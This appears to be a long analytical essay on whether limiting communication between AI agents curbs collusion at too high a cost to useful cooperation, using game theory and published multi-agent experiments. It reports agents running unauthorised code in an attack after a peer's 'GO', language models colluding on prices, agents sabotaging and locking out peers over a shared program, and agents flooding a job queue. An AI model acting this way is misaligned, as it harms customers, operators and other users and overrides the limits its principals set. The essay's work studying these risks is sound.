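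Agents also need to recognise one another to avoid being misled. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's system. According to OpenAI, another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. To refuse unauthorised instructions, an agent must be able to tell who has authority. An operator could hide peers' identities and still let agents verify their supervisor, but the agents would then have no record of which peers had given them bad advice.

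### Repeated dealings

One-off encounters prevent retaliation. Idowu and colleagues compare them to sealed-bid auctions, where participants act without seeing what the others are doing, so they have less opportunity to signal or punish. We can calculate how much this matters using the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. An agent gets T = 5 if it cheats while the other cooperates, R = 3 if both cooperate, and P = 1 if both cheat.

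Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that both agents cooperate until somebody cheats, after which both cheat for good. An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

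δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. When δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so each agent does better by cheating immediately.

These payoffs could describe two different agreements. One is a price cartel that costs customers 4 a round. The other is a truce between agents that had been damaging each other's work. Outsiders gain 2 a round from the truce because the services they use keep running.

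| | Price cartel | Truce |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each agent while the agreement holds | 3 a round | 3 a round |
| Effect on outsiders while it holds | −4 a round | +2 a round |
| Lowest δ at which it holds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected effect on outsiders at δ = 0.9 | −40 | +20 |
| Expected effect on outsiders at δ = 0.4 | 0, the cartel ends | 0, the truce ends |

The condition doesn't include payoffs to outsiders, so an operator who cuts δ from 0.9 to 0.4 ends both the cartel and the truce, and no value of δ ends only the cartel. Outsiders benefit from the cut only if cartels make up more than a third of such agreements, because each cartel harms them twice as much as each truce helps them. That calculation leaves out what the agents' principals lose when a truce ends.

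Wiping memories and changing names work through the same inequality. Suppose that whenever another round follows, there is a chance w that both agents have forgotten the past and start afresh by cooperating. The condition becomes

δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With δ at 0.9, forgetting half the time reduces the left-hand side to 0.45, which is again too low for either agreement. A fine on price-fixing, however, would lower the cartel's payoffs but not the truce's.

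### Commitments, numbers and similarity

Agents that can make binding commitments can cooperate without expecting to interact again. Suppose each of two agents leaves a deposit of 2.5 with a third party and forfeits it by cheating. Cheating against a cooperator now yields 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cheating against a cheater yields 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both agents should therefore cooperate even in a single round, whether they are sharing a computing cluster or keeping prices high. A platform can deny them this option by refusing to hold deposits or enforce their agreements, but doing so removes it for sharing the cluster as well as for fixing prices.

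The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties that might predict how agents will deal with one another. They include whether an agent can convince others that it will keep a commitment, for instance by giving up some of its own options, and whether it keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off. The list also covers how heavily an agent discounts the future and whether it expects its reputation to matter. The foundation does not label any of these properties desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. It adds that developers may have such strong financial reasons to build some of them that the practical question becomes how to live with the risks.

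The effect of group size depends on the kind of collusion. Suppose that n sellers share a profit of 1, and that one seller can take all of it for a single round by undercutting, after which nobody earns anything. Then T = 1, R = 1/n and P = 0, and the cartel holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty, so a platform can make such a cartel harder to sustain by admitting more sellers. Cahyono cites experiments in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. But twenty agents with the same payoffs would find it just as hard to sustain a truce over a shared cluster. For swarms, the number of agents should instead be capped, because a group that pools discoveries can gain from extra members and continue when some refuse. The cap would also restrict permitted projects such as Anthropic's 45-agent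 search for security flaws.

Mixing models makes it harder for agents to predict one another. Cahyono cites evidence that models from the same family are more likely than models from different families to pick the same option without exchanging messages. Colluders can exploit this predictability, but it also helps agents that only need to stay out of one another's way. The two drivers trained on different conventions failed because they lacked it. Mixing models may also offer little protection if the incentive to collude remains. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a fresh agent of a different model and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Giving agents conflicting goals has a similar drawback, since it weakens their interest in legitimate joint work as well as in collusion.

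### Learners that cannot collude

A developer might instead change how agents learn, while leaving them free to meet and remember. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that some learning algorithms cannot sustain high prices in a standard model of a market with two sellers, even if the same two sellers compete indefinitely.

In a simple version of the model, the sellers offer identical products at no cost to themselves, and every customer buys from one of them. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q gets the share

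1 / (1 + e^(p − q))

of the customers. A lower price therefore wins a larger share, but not the whole market. The competitive price, from which neither seller would gain by moving alone, is 2, and each seller then earns 1. If both charged 10, each would earn 5, but a seller that cut its price to 8 would earn about 7.

The theorem is about learners that come to avoid any price that would almost always have earned less than one particular alternative. Price a is dominated by price b after t rounds, with tolerance η, if a would have earned at least as much as b in at most ηt of those rounds. A learner is "domination-avoiding" if, for every ε > 0, there is a tolerance η > 0 at which it ends up choosing dominated prices in at most a share ε of all rounds. This must be true whatever its opponent does.

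High prices then disappear one after another. If the sellers may charge any whole number up to 10, a price of 8 earns more than a price of 10 whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to avoid 10. Once the highest prices are gone, the next highest become bad choices too. A price of 5 earns more than 3 against a rival that charges 10, but 3 earns more once the rival no longer charges above 5. Prices that are too low disappear in a similar way. In the long run, both sellers stay within two steps of the competitive price in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

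The proof assumes that both sellers learn in this way, have the same products and costs, and choose from a finite list of prices that includes the competitive price or has prices on both sides of it. It covers only the long run and does not show how long prices take to fall. Several standard algorithms learn in this way, including common versions of multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts towards the choices that have done best. Nisan and Zerah ran one version for a million rounds with 15 possible prices, and it settled at the competitive price. But they also prove that two sellers can keep prices arbitrarily high even if each has low external regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best fixed price in hindsight.

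The theorem does not apply to far-sighted agents. Nisan and Zerah cite earlier simulations of this market by Calvano and colleagues, in which sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that takes expected future rewards into account. The sellers typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. They could learn that undercutting today leads to low prices tomorrow, whereas a domination-avoiding learner cannot accept less now to get more later. Nisan and Zerah compare this to failing the marshmallow test, in which a child can have a second sweet by waiting to eat the first. They consider this the main limitation of their result, because sufficiently clever agents will be able to wait. They also note that commercial language models have colluded in this market.

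The same short-sightedness rules out some useful cooperation. The general form of the theorem covers any finite game with any number of players, provided they are all domination-avoiding. It therefore applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Two domination-avoiding learners will end up cheating almost all the time, whether cooperating would mean maintaining a cartel or a truce, and even if they are certain to meet again. Nisan and Zerah remark that spontaneous cooperation is highly desirable in autonomous navigation, network routing and resource allocation, but they leave open how to design agents that cooperate in those settings and not in markets.

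Some coordination could still survive. When two drivers choose a side of the road, neither side is dominated, because each is the better choice if the other driver picks it too. A firm could also make the measure selective by using short-sighted learners only to set prices and letting its other agents plan ahead. Customers would have the theorem's protection, though, only if the rival firm also used short-sighted learners to set prices.

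### Where cartels and truces differ

The calculation with δ gave the cartel and the truce identical payoffs. Real agreements differ in ways that a restriction might exploit, most obviously in their need for secrecy. A cartel usually has to hide from its customers and the authorities, while two agents can agree in public to stop deleting each other's files. An operator who closes private channels and leaves a monitored one open should therefore hinder the cartel more than the truce. Cahyono cites simulated workplaces in which a private channel let agents form coalitions that gained at their team's expense. But Anthropic's agents reached collusive prices through public signals. Honest agents also sometimes need privacy, because a buyer's agent that has to reveal its highest acceptable price will probably end up paying it.

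The number of parties is a less dependable guide. A price cartel may need every large seller in a market, while a truce may need only two agents. But some markets have only two sellers, and a truce over a computing cluster must include everyone who can overload it.

The need for punishment matters most to the third premise, that useful cooperation needs the same abilities as collusion. That premise is too strong when agents gain nothing by breaking an agreement, as is often the case when they share a goal. If two such agents split a set of files to search, neither benefits from secretly searching the other's half. In the formula, T is then no larger than R, so the threshold is zero or less and cooperation holds even in a single encounter. The agents still need to learn how the work is divided, but they don't need retaliation, deposits or long memories of one another. An operator could therefore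 remove several of the seven abilities with little harm to their cooperation.

Between these agents and the cartel lie agreements that are tempting to break, though not equally so. If T were 3.5 for the truce, its threshold would be 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and it would survive a cut in δ to 0.4 that ended the cartel. The difference can also run the other way. In the simple version of Nisan and Zerah's market, two sellers that both charge 10 earn 5 each, the best undercutting price earns about 7.05, and competition earns each of them 1. If the sellers plan ahead and punish cheating for good, the threshold is

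(7.05 − 5) / (7.05 − 1) ≈ 0.34.

A cut to 0.4 would end the truce under the original payoffs but leave this cartel in place. Shorter dealings end the agreements that are most tempting to break, which may not be the ones that harm outsiders.

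## What restrictions cost in joint work and automated research

Even agents that share a goal have to find out who is doing what. The cleanest way to measure how much they lose when they can't communicate is to give the same agents the same task and budget, once with a channel between them and once without. Researchers seldom do this. More often they compare a group with a single agent, or two groups that differ in several ways at once, so the headline figures can overstate or understate the loss.

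### Searching for security flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws, in which 45 agents shared a forum, seems at first to show that contact is worth a great deal. Dividing the number of flaws by the millions of tokens used gives

266 / 27 ≈ 9.9 flaws for the swarm and 21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2 for the separate agents.

This threefold difference cannot be attributed to the forum, because about half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Excluding those leaves roughly 133 flaws, or about 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis, which is justifiable because the separate agents found only 21 flaws. If flaws turn up at random at a steady rate, that count is compatible with a true yield of anywhere from about 2 to 4.9 per million tokens. But the figures are just as compatible with the swarm being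 about 50% more productive than the separate agents. Its advantage could be even larger, since the calculation also includes tokens it spent outside the core directories.

A more precise figure still wouldn't measure the value of the forum, because the swarm also chose its own targets and ran for much longer. To isolate the forum's effect, Anthropic would have needed 45 agents with the same freedom but no way to write to one another, and it reports no such group. Anthropic predicts that groups whose members specialise, as the swarm's did, will come to dominate uncoordinated search. But a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the forum.

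The two searches had 12 findings in common, a small share of the swarm's 266 but more than half of the separate agents' 21. The separate agents missed most of what the swarm found partly because they used a quarter as many tokens and had a smaller area to search. The swarm missed nine flaws that the separate agents found in the places Anthropic had assigned them. An operator who wants complete coverage therefore has a reason to assign agents places to search, which requires no contact between them.

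Silence probably does little harm in this task partly because, as Anthropic points out, the agents did not rely on one another's work. If one missed a flaw, the others' searches did not suffer.

### Building software together

Agents that write a program together do rely on one another. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tracked the share of proposed changes, or "pull requests", that made it into the main version of the game. It also measured how much code the agents shared. For each file an agent had worked on, it took the proportion written by other agents, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would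 score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score near zero means that the agent worked mostly alone.

The share of merged changes fell as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, merged most of its changes while also working on shared files.

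All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the interface, so a high merge rate doesn't prove that the output was useful. Every swarm also had a forum, so the experiment can't show how much closing it would have hindered the work. It does show that the effect of restrictions would depend on the model. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had already separated their work, so an operator who separated their files would have changed little. The same restriction would have disrupted Sonnet 5's work more. If later models resemble Sonnet 5, blanket measures will disrupt more useful cooperation, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

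*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the clean comparison. It contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same code, which usually required changes to overlapping or interdependent parts. Each agent worked on its own copy and saw only its own feature, but the two could message each other at any time. The study then merged the copies and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, it also gave both features to one agent, and ran pairs that could not message each other.

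Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Removing the message tool made no statistically significant difference to the success rate of any of the five models tested. Most of the models did use messages to avoid conflicting edits, and messaging took up to 20% of their steps. When agents stated a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of tasks ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on where to edit is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use.

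On these results, banning messages between the two programming agents would not have measurably reduced their success, and using only one agent would have worked better still. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by hand and attributed 42% to agents that acted as if they had never been told their partner's plan, 32% to promises that agents broke or that their partners could not check, and 26% to poor communication. Agents could not see their partner's copy of the code, so they had to trust the partner's claims about what it had added. Keeping separate copies is also a restriction, and one that an operator might well impose to keep agents apart. CooperBench may therefore reflect the harm done by isolation as much as the failure of messages to help. The researchers suggest making promises easier to check, for example by having agents paste in the exact form of a function they have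 agreed on.

In a test on 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unsurprising if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, 68.6% for two would imply about 83% for each and 47% for all four. The observed 30% suggests that agents in larger groups also interfered with one another.

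### Pooling partial evidence

A single agent can't replace a group when it can't see all the relevant information. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the facts that should have decided the choice. The group discussed the options and then voted.

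Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Without discussion, most agents would have had only misleading evidence, so nearly all of Mythos 5's success probably came from talking. A ban on communication would have prevented most of the Mythos 5 groups' correct decisions but made little difference to the other groups.

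*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies how such discussions change with the size of the group. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, which belongs to one of 28 countries. A red and white piece might fit several flags, while a piece with a rare colour might be enough to identify the country. In the main version, one agent at a time tells another which country it suspects and why, and each agent remembers the last eight messages it has received.

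Copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were more accurate on average after discussion than in their first guesses. Accuracy after discussion peaked in groups of 16 agents and declined in larger ones. Roughly 30% of the four-agent groups agreed on the wrong country. None of the largest groups, with 128 agents, did so, but nearly 60% of them ended up split between rival answers, usually the right country and a plausible alternative.

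A simple model explains most of this. Suppose each agent has a 29% chance of receiving a fragment that convinces it of the true answer, a 16% chance of one that convinces it of a particular wrong answer, and otherwise an ambiguous fragment. These are close to the values that Pavlova and Tanaka use to illustrate their theory. Convinced agents never change their minds, while the others copy what they hear. If a is the chance of a given kind of convincing fragment, the probability that nobody in a group of N agents receives one is

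(1 − a)^N.

| Agents | Chance that nobody is convinced of the truth | Chance that nobody is convinced of the rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 6% | 25% |
| 16 | under 1% | 6% |

In a small group, often no agent stops an error from spreading. A large group nearly always contains stubborn supporters of both answers, so the undecided agents keep hearing from each side. Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge that this alone does not make average accuracy fall. Their model reproduced the peak in accuracy only after they fed in the mixture of evidence from their actual runs, and it then put the peak at 32 agents instead of 16.

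In this game, capping the group at 16 agents would have lost nothing, but capping it at four would have produced more confident mistakes. The value of communication also depended on how agents used it. In another version, where every agent saw all the others' current answers, Pavlova and Tanaka changed only the instructions. On average, 54% of agents had the right answer when told to largely ignore the others' answers, and 81% did when told to treat them as strong evidence. When agents talked in pairs, however, deferring too much made them less accurate. The researchers warn against applying any of this directly to deployed swarms, since the game is deliberately simple and the results depend on details such as prompt wording.

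Adding participants also brought little benefit in another test. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) tested groups of agents on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which evidence would test a rule. Discussion among three agents raised their average score from 0.721 to 0.789. Discussion among five raised it from 0.719 to 0.798, which was not a statistically reliable improvement over groups of three. Agents that started out wrong did correct themselves somewhat more often in the larger groups.

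### Teams of automated researchers

AI companies hope that agents will do much of their research, including research on how to make AI safe. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. It invokes Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If agents do a fraction p of the work and do it s times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

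1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose agents do 80% of the work on a project, ten times as fast as people would. The project then runs 3.6 times as fast as it would with people alone. A restriction that halves the agents' speed lowers that factor to 2.8, slowing the project by about 22%. If agents also take over most of the reviewing, leaving people with 5% of the work, the same restriction lowers the factor from 6.9 to 4.2, a loss of about 40%. Restrictions on agents therefore slow projects more as companies automate more, because human work takes up a smaller share of the total time.

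Anthropic has used teams of agents to research how to fix faults in AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small language model, such as a tendency to deceive or to agree with whatever a user believes. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and waited for an automated monitor to approve the code. It then trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. Each result and its code went to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods so that other agents could extend the best ones.

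The teams made progress on all ten faults they worked on. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of them, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how well they typically did.

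These agents did share their findings, and Chen and colleagues intended them to build on one another's work instead of duplicating it. The contest with human researchers can't show how much sharing added, because the agents also had a literature survey, a great deal of computing time and constant feedback. Sharing helps only when an agent improves on something another agent found. If the 150 attempts had been unrelated guesses, the forum would have added nothing, because the operator could have picked the best one at the end anyway. With five agents sharing, each could draw on about 150 results instead of about 30 of its own. Scores rose steadily, which suggests that later attempts did build on earlier ones, but the agents may have been building on their own results. Each agent kept a memory file of what it had tried, and an operator who erased these files would have removed the progress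 that came from an agent building on its own work too.

An earlier Anthropic project gives a better idea of what makes such teams productive. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the unreliable labels that a weaker model provides. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

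Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They too shared findings and code. But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the top methods to Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The team did much better when each agent started with a different research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, although they had a forum where they could have agreed to spread out. Copies of one model seem prone to making similar choices whether or not they communicate. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, and over half the agents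 chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting a team with a human researcher's idea, but they gave the whole team a single idea, while Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different one. For teams like these, a short list of assignments at the start may prevent more duplication than any amount of conversation, and operators can still provide one under almost any restriction on contact. The forum lets agents share results that nobody could have put on the list in advance, and operators can provide that without allowing private messages. A ban on private channels would probably do little harm to such teams, but separating their storage could leave each agent to rediscover what the others already know.

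### Whether a coordinator is enough

People who favour restrictions could extend this reasoning to argue that peers hardly need to be in contact. An operator can divide the work in advance, have every agent report to one coordinator, and give any job that can't be divided to a single agent. If this hierarchy captures most of the benefit of cooperation, forbidding direct contact between the other agents does little harm to their joint work.

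*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test. It compares a single agent with four ways of organising a group, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. In one design, the agents worked separately and a final step simply joined their answers. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a third, the agents debated as peers until they agreed. A hybrid combined a coordinator with some contact between peers, and usually did no better than the simpler designs. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five of the six sets.

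| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Research on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Average of the five | 48 | 39 | 47 | 49 |

Switching from debating peers to a coordinator lowers the success rate by about two percentage points on average, while switching to separate agents lowers it by ten. On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, separate agents did about as well (35%) as one agent (34%), and a coordinator reduced success to 28%.

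The objection is strongest for work that splits into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Even agents that worked separately achieved a large part of the gain. The search for security flaws has a similar structure. The objection is weakest for tasks in which each step depends on the last. Making an object in Minecraft may only require looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. Groups of agents turned these steps into separate jobs and spent their effort reporting to one another, so a ban on groups would have improved the results.

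Kim and colleagues found that extra agents also tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is the best supported of their general findings, and it means restrictions reduce performance least on tasks that models already do fairly well.

In web research and office work, by contrast, peers outperformed a coordinator by three or four points. Differences this small deserve little confidence. In the software tests, for instance, each combination of model and design attempted only 20 problems. Some of the larger differences are also questionable. The design with separate agents had no step for comparing their answers or even counting votes, so an operator who added one could probably get better results from separate agents than the table shows. Kim and colleagues also say that every design had the same total token budget, but they report that a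 single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the groups with a coordinator. These claims can't both be true, because the success rates are nearly equal.

Coordinators helped less in other experiments. Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive in some of its game-building swarms and told the rest to take assignments from it, which made little difference. In a version of the flag game, a manager that saw no part of the flag collected reports from eight agents and gave the final answer. It was right 57% of the time when the manager was GPT-5.4 and about 48% when it was GPT-4o, so the result depended on the ability of the one agent that received every report. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that designs between full central control and full independence were the most accurate in several settings, while designs at or near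 one of those extremes were better in others.

There is too little evidence to tell whether a coordinator would be enough for long research projects. Kim and colleagues' trials used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning, whereas Anthropic's security swarm used about 600,000 for each of its 45 agents. A coordinator on a project of that size has to condense far more material and may leave out a result that an agent needs. But Anthropic's voting experiment gives a reason to prefer a coordinator when one agent can read all the facts. A single agent given all of them was nearly always right, and groups that had to discuss them did worse, even when the agents were Mythos 5.

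This assumes an operator who can appoint the coordinator and require the other agents to report everything they know. A company can do that with its own agents, but agents that work for rival firms have no common operator, and their firms may not want them to reveal everything. If those agents can't deal with one another directly, they may have no way to work together.

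## What restrictions cost in conflicts between agents

Agents that serve different principals may want things they cannot all have, such as the same computing time or the final say over one program. Without a way to settle such disputes, they may wreck one another's work. Bargaining theory explains why parties fight even when a deal would leave both better off, and therefore what agents need in order to avoid conflict.

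### Why agents fight when both lose

Suppose agents A and B both want 100 hours on a computing cluster. They can agree on a split, or each can try to lock the other out. Each has an even chance of winning such a fight, which costs both of them work worth 10 hours, win or lose. Fighting is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

to each agent. Any split that gives both at least 40 hours is as good or better, so they have a wide range of deals to choose from. A fight wastes 20 hours that they could have shared.

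Private information can stop them from finding a deal. Say there is a 30% chance that A is strong and would win 80% of the time. A knows whether it is strong, but B does not. A strong A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a fight and rejects anything less. B can make one offer. If it offers 70 hours, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If it offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A fights and leaves B with 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. On average, the low offer is worth

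0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45

to B, so B makes it, and three times in ten the agents fight. If a strong A could prove its strength, B would offer 70 and keep 30 instead of 10. Merely claiming to be strong wouldn't help, because a weak A would make the same claim.

Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to an agreement. Suppose both agents know everything, the cluster offers 100 hours a week for four weeks, and the winner of a fight takes all the remaining hours. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from the second week A would win 90% of the time. Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 hours to each, so both would prefer an equal split of 200 hours each. But from the second week A could expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 of the remaining 300 hours by fighting, which leaves B at most 40. Even if A gives up the whole first week, B can get no more than 140 hours without fighting.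 B therefore attacks at once, although both would be better off if A could commit to the equal split.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophical paper, applies this kind of model to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It argues that failures of information are especially likely in such conflicts because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Agents may have the same difficulty assessing one another, but they might also have remedies that people lack. For instance, they could read each other's code and cooperate only with a program that will cooperate in return, as Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). The simplest version of this works only if the two programs are identical, though later versions are more robust.

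Agents clever enough to fight may still fail to avoid it, for two reasons given in the series of posts that includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They may be unable to avoid a fight that they themselves consider harmful, and a fight that people consider harmful may not harm anything the agents care about. Proof and binding promises don't remove every cause of conflict either. Two agents may insist on different deals, each expecting the other to give way, or one may want to harm the other.

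Still, the two examples suggest that blanket measures could block useful cooperation. If an operator closes the channel between A and B, A cannot prove anything to B, and B cannot make an offer. A also cannot bind itself if the platform refuses to enforce agreements.

### Agents that almost agree

Agents can end up with a terrible result even if they want nearly the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care about this overall quality, and the agents care about almost nothing else. Each receives a payoff equal to the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equally good.

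| Quality both agents choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to one that goes a level lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | cannot go lower |

If both agents choose the same quality above 0, each would gain by going slightly lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own payoff, would end up there. No payoff in the game differs from the overall quality by more than 4, and with more quality levels the agents' goals could come arbitrarily close to people's. So training each agent to want almost exactly the right thing is not enough to prevent a bad outcome. The same game could arise between two agents that are perfectly loyal to different groups of people, if the groups disagree a little.

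As in the prisoner's dilemma, promises alone would not be enough. Suppose a platform fines any agent 1.5 for delivering less than 7. An agent that drops to 6 then gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 instead of 9, so two agents that both choose 7 will stay there. But two agents that both choose 0 will also stay there, because each gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while one that raised its quality to 7 alone would avoid the fine but get 0. The agents need the fine to keep their promises, and they may need a message to settle on 7 rather than 0.

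Repeated dealings can replace a fine, but Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that this may be brittle. They cite a model of a social network in which an agent that cheats one partner may lose others as the news spreads. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to nobody. If limits on what agents may tell one another work in the same way, a series of small restrictions could leave cooperation intact until one of them ends it altogether.

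### Three agents and one program

Anthropic told three copies of one model to port the same program, each to a different language, so no way of dividing the work could resolve the conflict. It based the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 episodes with each model, watching the agents for four hours at a time. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and sabotage followed.

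Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can resort to force more quickly. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, and weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

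The truces usually came after agents recognised that the others were following contradictory orders and were not hostile. An agent's orders were private information, like A's strength in the bargaining example, but the agent had little reason to lie about them, so a note such as "I was told to use Go" would have been credible. The agents left such explanations in files and in the messages attached to code changes. The older models could write there too but seldom made peace, so having a channel was not enough.

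Anthropic ran no episodes without a communication channel. Without one, the agents could still have fought in all the same ways, because they did so through their control of a shared machine. An operator who removed their power to lock one another out would have prevented much of the sabotage without restricting communication. But the agents would still have had to find out why their work kept disappearing, and somebody would still have had to choose a language.

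### The queue that agents flooded

Agents can also ruin a shared system without sabotaging anyone. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose ten agents each request a place once a second, and the system hands out places in proportion to requests, so each agent gets 10% of them. An agent that starts asking 30 times a second gets 30/39 of the places, or 77%, so each agent is tempted to ask more often. Once all ten ask that often, each is back at 10%, and the system spends its time rejecting requests.

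Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. It reports no test of such a forum. Limiting each agent to one request a second would also remove the temptation in this example, without requiring the agents to communicate. However, someone would have to control the queue and be able to tell the agents apart.

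### A fishery without discussion

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of agents that could talk to each other with groups that could not. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents secretly choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but fishing ends if the stock falls below 5. Together, the agents can safely take half the fish, or 10 tons each from a full lake. If each takes 12 tons every month, the stock is down to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

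GPT-4o, the best model of the time, sustained the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, for twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion between agents for the four models that did this in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%. Agents that could talk had agreed, in most of their conversations, on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

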